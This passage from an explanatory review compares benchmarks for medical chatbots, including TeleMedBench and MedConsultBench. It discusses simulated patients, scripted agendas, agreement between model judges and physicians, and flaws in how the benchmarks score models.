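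On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors no longer led. Their original replies scored 50.3, compared with 50.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Physicians who had ample time and could look things up scored 60.1, which is further evidence that routine online replies understate what doctors can do.

Physicians also graded Claude Opus 4.7's answers to a different 200 cases, using the same rubrics as three model judges. They agreed with the judges on most criteria (0.81 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but gave an average score of 59.5, compared with the judges' 49.3 to 52.7, mainly because they were more willing to count positive criteria as met. The published scores are therefore probably lower than physicians would give, although the same judge graded both the doctors and the models.

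Leading models scored 14 to 20 points higher with images than without them. The cases were chosen because their images mattered, so a large difference is unsurprising.

The result most relevant to live conversation is that doctors scored about 70 when they needed to take a history, while every model scored below 50. This suggests that the models often answered when they should have asked a question. But the test ends before the patient can respond, so it can't show whether a model would have used the answer well. A good new question also earns credit only if it meets a criterion in the rubric. And before the recording stops, the doctor may already have learned facts that the model would never have asked for.

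### Giving the patient a script

*TeleMedBench* lets the conversation continue, with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing the patient. Its 996 cases include 417 real Chinese consultations, which the developers keep private. Each case has a script with three main parts:

- **Facts:** the patient's symptoms, history, test results and treatment.
- **Manner of speaking:** how readily the speaker volunteers information, how distressed they are and how well they understand medical terms.
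- **Agenda:** an ordered list of things to ask or reveal, each with a condition for raising it.

For the private cases, the agenda comes from what the real patient did. In one, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay detecting a recurrence, then worries about radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent scans. A script for the woman with the sore calf could have her mention the $900 bill after the chatbot recommends the ER. The chatbot would then have to respond to her objection, which might not come up in a test of a single reply.

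The script also needs a rule for questions it doesn't cover. The simulated patient should usually say that they don't know, but the instructions allow a small invented detail when a real person could not plausibly be unsure. Most people know whether they are short of breath, so Gemini might invent an answer to that question, which is the most important one to ask about the calf. If it invented a "yes", the right advice would change from going to the hospital today to calling an ambulance, but the reference answer would stay the same.

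A chatbot passes a case only if its care plan, its communication and its use of tools (such as those for ordering tests and writing the final note) all meet the standard. Language models drafted the reference plans, and at least two physicians reviewed each one. The table shows the share of private cases that each of five models passed when given the patients' images.

| Model | Care plan | Communication | Tools | All three |
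|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.0% | 80.6% | 69.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.2% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.0% | 74.5% | 39.3% | 11.8% |
| HY-4 | 49.2% | 68.0% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 48.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column doesn't mean that at least four in five conversations were unsafe, because many failures involved tools or the format of the note, which matter little to someone asking a public chatbot for advice. The care plan is also a strict test, because one unacceptable part, such as a missing follow-up, fails the whole plan. On the public cases, GPT-6 Astra met the standard for referrals 86% of the time but for medication only 43%.

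Full conversations on the public cases showed a pattern that a single reply would hide. Models that asked more questions tended to produce better care plans but also more misleading statements. Qwen3.8-Max asked about 23 questions per case and made at least one misleading or potentially harmful statement in 8.8% of conversations, while GPT-6 Astra asked 13 to 14 and did so in 0.2%. The questions may not have caused the errors, since models that ask more also write longer replies, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

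Model judges graded the conversations as pass or fail. When they rescored the same conversations from four models, the overall verdict stayed the same in 90–94% of cases. This shows that the judges are fairly consistent, but not that physicians would reach the same verdicts.

### Learning the questions from doctors

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, used 35,792 real online consultations to work out what a chatbot should ask. They sorted the doctors' questions into 100 types, such as when a symptom began or which medicines the patient takes, and estimated which type usually comes next. If one type came before another in at least 80% of the consultations that contained both, they made that order a rule. They also listed up to 12 necessary facts for each diagnosis, drawing on past cases, guidelines and clinicians' judgment.

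During the test, a program matches each of the chatbot's questions to the nearest type and releases the corresponding facts. A question outside the 100 types gets a fixed, evasive reply. Doctors seldom ask whether anything is keeping a patient from going to the hospital, so a chatbot that asked the woman with the sore calf this question might get only the evasive reply. After up to 20 questions, the chatbot gives a diagnosis and proposes treatment, then revises the treatment when the patient raises a problem such as cost.

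Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the 19 models, all of which date from January 2026 or earlier. The table compares it with the real consultations.

| Measure | Real consultations | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question that doctors would be likely to ask next | 58.5% | 55% |
| Broke a rule about the order of questions | 1.3% | 11% |
| Identified the main diagnoses (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
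| Revised the treatment successfully | 81% | 49% |

In the real consultations, more than 40% of the doctors' questions did not match the expected ones, so the first measure shows how typical a question is, not how good it is. The doctors' near-perfect result for order is unsurprising, because the rules describe what doctors usually do. Usual practice can be a poor standard, as the standardized patients' consultations on Chinese platforms showed.

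The measure of completeness has a more serious flaw:

score = (necessary facts obtained ÷ all necessary facts) × (20 ÷ questions asked).

A chatbot that obtains half of the facts in 5 questions scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. One that obtains all of them in 15 questions scores 1 × 1.33 = 1.33. The formula can therefore give a chatbot a higher score for making a diagnosis before it has asked about a dangerous symptom.

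Qiao and colleagues checked their model judges against clinicians, using 200 examples for each measure that needed a judgment. Agreement between the judges and clinicians ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 between clinicians. The judges are therefore reasonably reliable, but the check doesn't cover the simulated patient.

### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

A simulated patient solves the problem of the unanswered question only if its answers resemble a real patient's. *TeleMedBench* reports that its simulated patient's replies agreed with the recorded facts 97.9–99.5% of the time and that the patient completed 98.3–99.3% of the agenda, depending on which of three models judged them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also played the patient, gave the highest figures. The agreement figure leaves out anything the script doesn't record, so it doesn't cover invented answers.

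The agenda figure is high partly because the simulated patient is instructed to raise every remaining item that still applies as the conversation ends, and to treat a question as open until the doctor has properly answered it. A real patient might forget the question, feel too embarrassed to ask it or simply log off. A chatbot that relies on the patient's persistence could therefore pass this test and still fail with real users.

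Qiao and colleagues don't compare their simulated patient with real ones. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully imitate how unreliable real patients can be because of distress or limited health knowledge. Zhou and colleagues rejected simulation because it often misses the unpredictability of real patients, but they cite earlier papers for this claim, including *MedConsultBench*, and didn't test it themselves.

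Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, built 44 virtual patients and found that people identified their replies less often than they would have by guessing. But a reply can sound human without being what a particular patient would have said. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared model-generated patients with people acting as patients with respiratory problems. The models reproduced the medical content well but differed in style and emotion, and most stuck more closely to the clinician's words than the people did. A simulated patient that does this could make a chatbot's questions seem clearer than they are. The comparison used automated measures that nobody had checked against clinicians' judgments.

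Better instructions can make simulated patients more realistic. In *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026), a model given basic instructions for playing a patient sounded too formal and showed little emotion. With a staged method, the model played an anxious patient who objected when the doctor suggested postponing a gastroscopy, saying the delay might leave the cause unclear. But more natural speech may not be enough, since Bean, Payne and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict the failures that occurred with real people in their trial.

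Researchers could test a simulator directly by giving it a real consultation up to one of the doctor's questions, then comparing its reply with the patient's. The comparison should cover both the wording and what the patient reveals or leaves out. *PSI-Bench* (2026) does something similar for simulated patients with depression by scoring how closely they match human reference data. Its scores agreed strongly with mental health professionals' judgments. The 417 private consultations would suit such a test, but it could cover only questions the doctors asked.

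Until simulators pass such tests, replay gives better evidence about whether a single reply is safe, because the patient's words are real and the model can't change what came before. Simulation is better for finding problems that develop over several messages, such as failing to follow up on an answer or giving in when the patient objects to the cost. A person should read the failed conversations to see whether the chatbot or the simulated patient caused the problem.

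### Could clinical records supply the scripts?

The public part of *TeleMedBench* gives some idea of how a test built from hospital notes would work. It includes 317 cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The BMJ*, which, like hospital notes, contain a clinician's account of the patient. The reports supply the medical facts but not the patient's agenda, so a model finds the private consultation with the most similar symptoms and adapts that patient's questions and behavior. The journal cases have about 3 agenda items each, compared with 6.6 for the real consultations, so they may be missing much of what patients ask or reveal.

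In one of the *BMJ* cases, a simulated patient first describes a white patch on his tongue, later mentions an ointment from a dentist, and only then says he has already had a biopsy. Claude Opus 5.5 had ordered a biopsy and cancelled it after he mentioned the earlier one. This is a useful test of whether a chatbot changes its plan when a patient discloses something late. But the patient, who doesn't have the report with him, recalls "a band-like lymphocytic infiltrate along the lamina propria". Few patients would remember that phrase, and it makes the diagnosis much easier.

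A hospital note about the woman with the sore calf would at least describe her breathing, so the simulated patient could answer the chatbot's question about it without inventing a reply. But the note would present the facts in the order clinicians use and leave out her worries and mistaken beliefs. A researcher would have to make those up or borrow them from another patient, whose worries might be quite different.

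A better script for a simulated patient would combine a real patient's first message with the record of their later care. The message would provide the patient's wording, their concerns and what they chose to mention first, and the record would provide answers to many of the chatbot's questions. Some of those answers would still be wrong for the time of the message, because symptoms can change before a patient reaches the hospital. If a patient became breathless on the way there, the simulated patient would report a symptom that the real one didn't have when they wrote.
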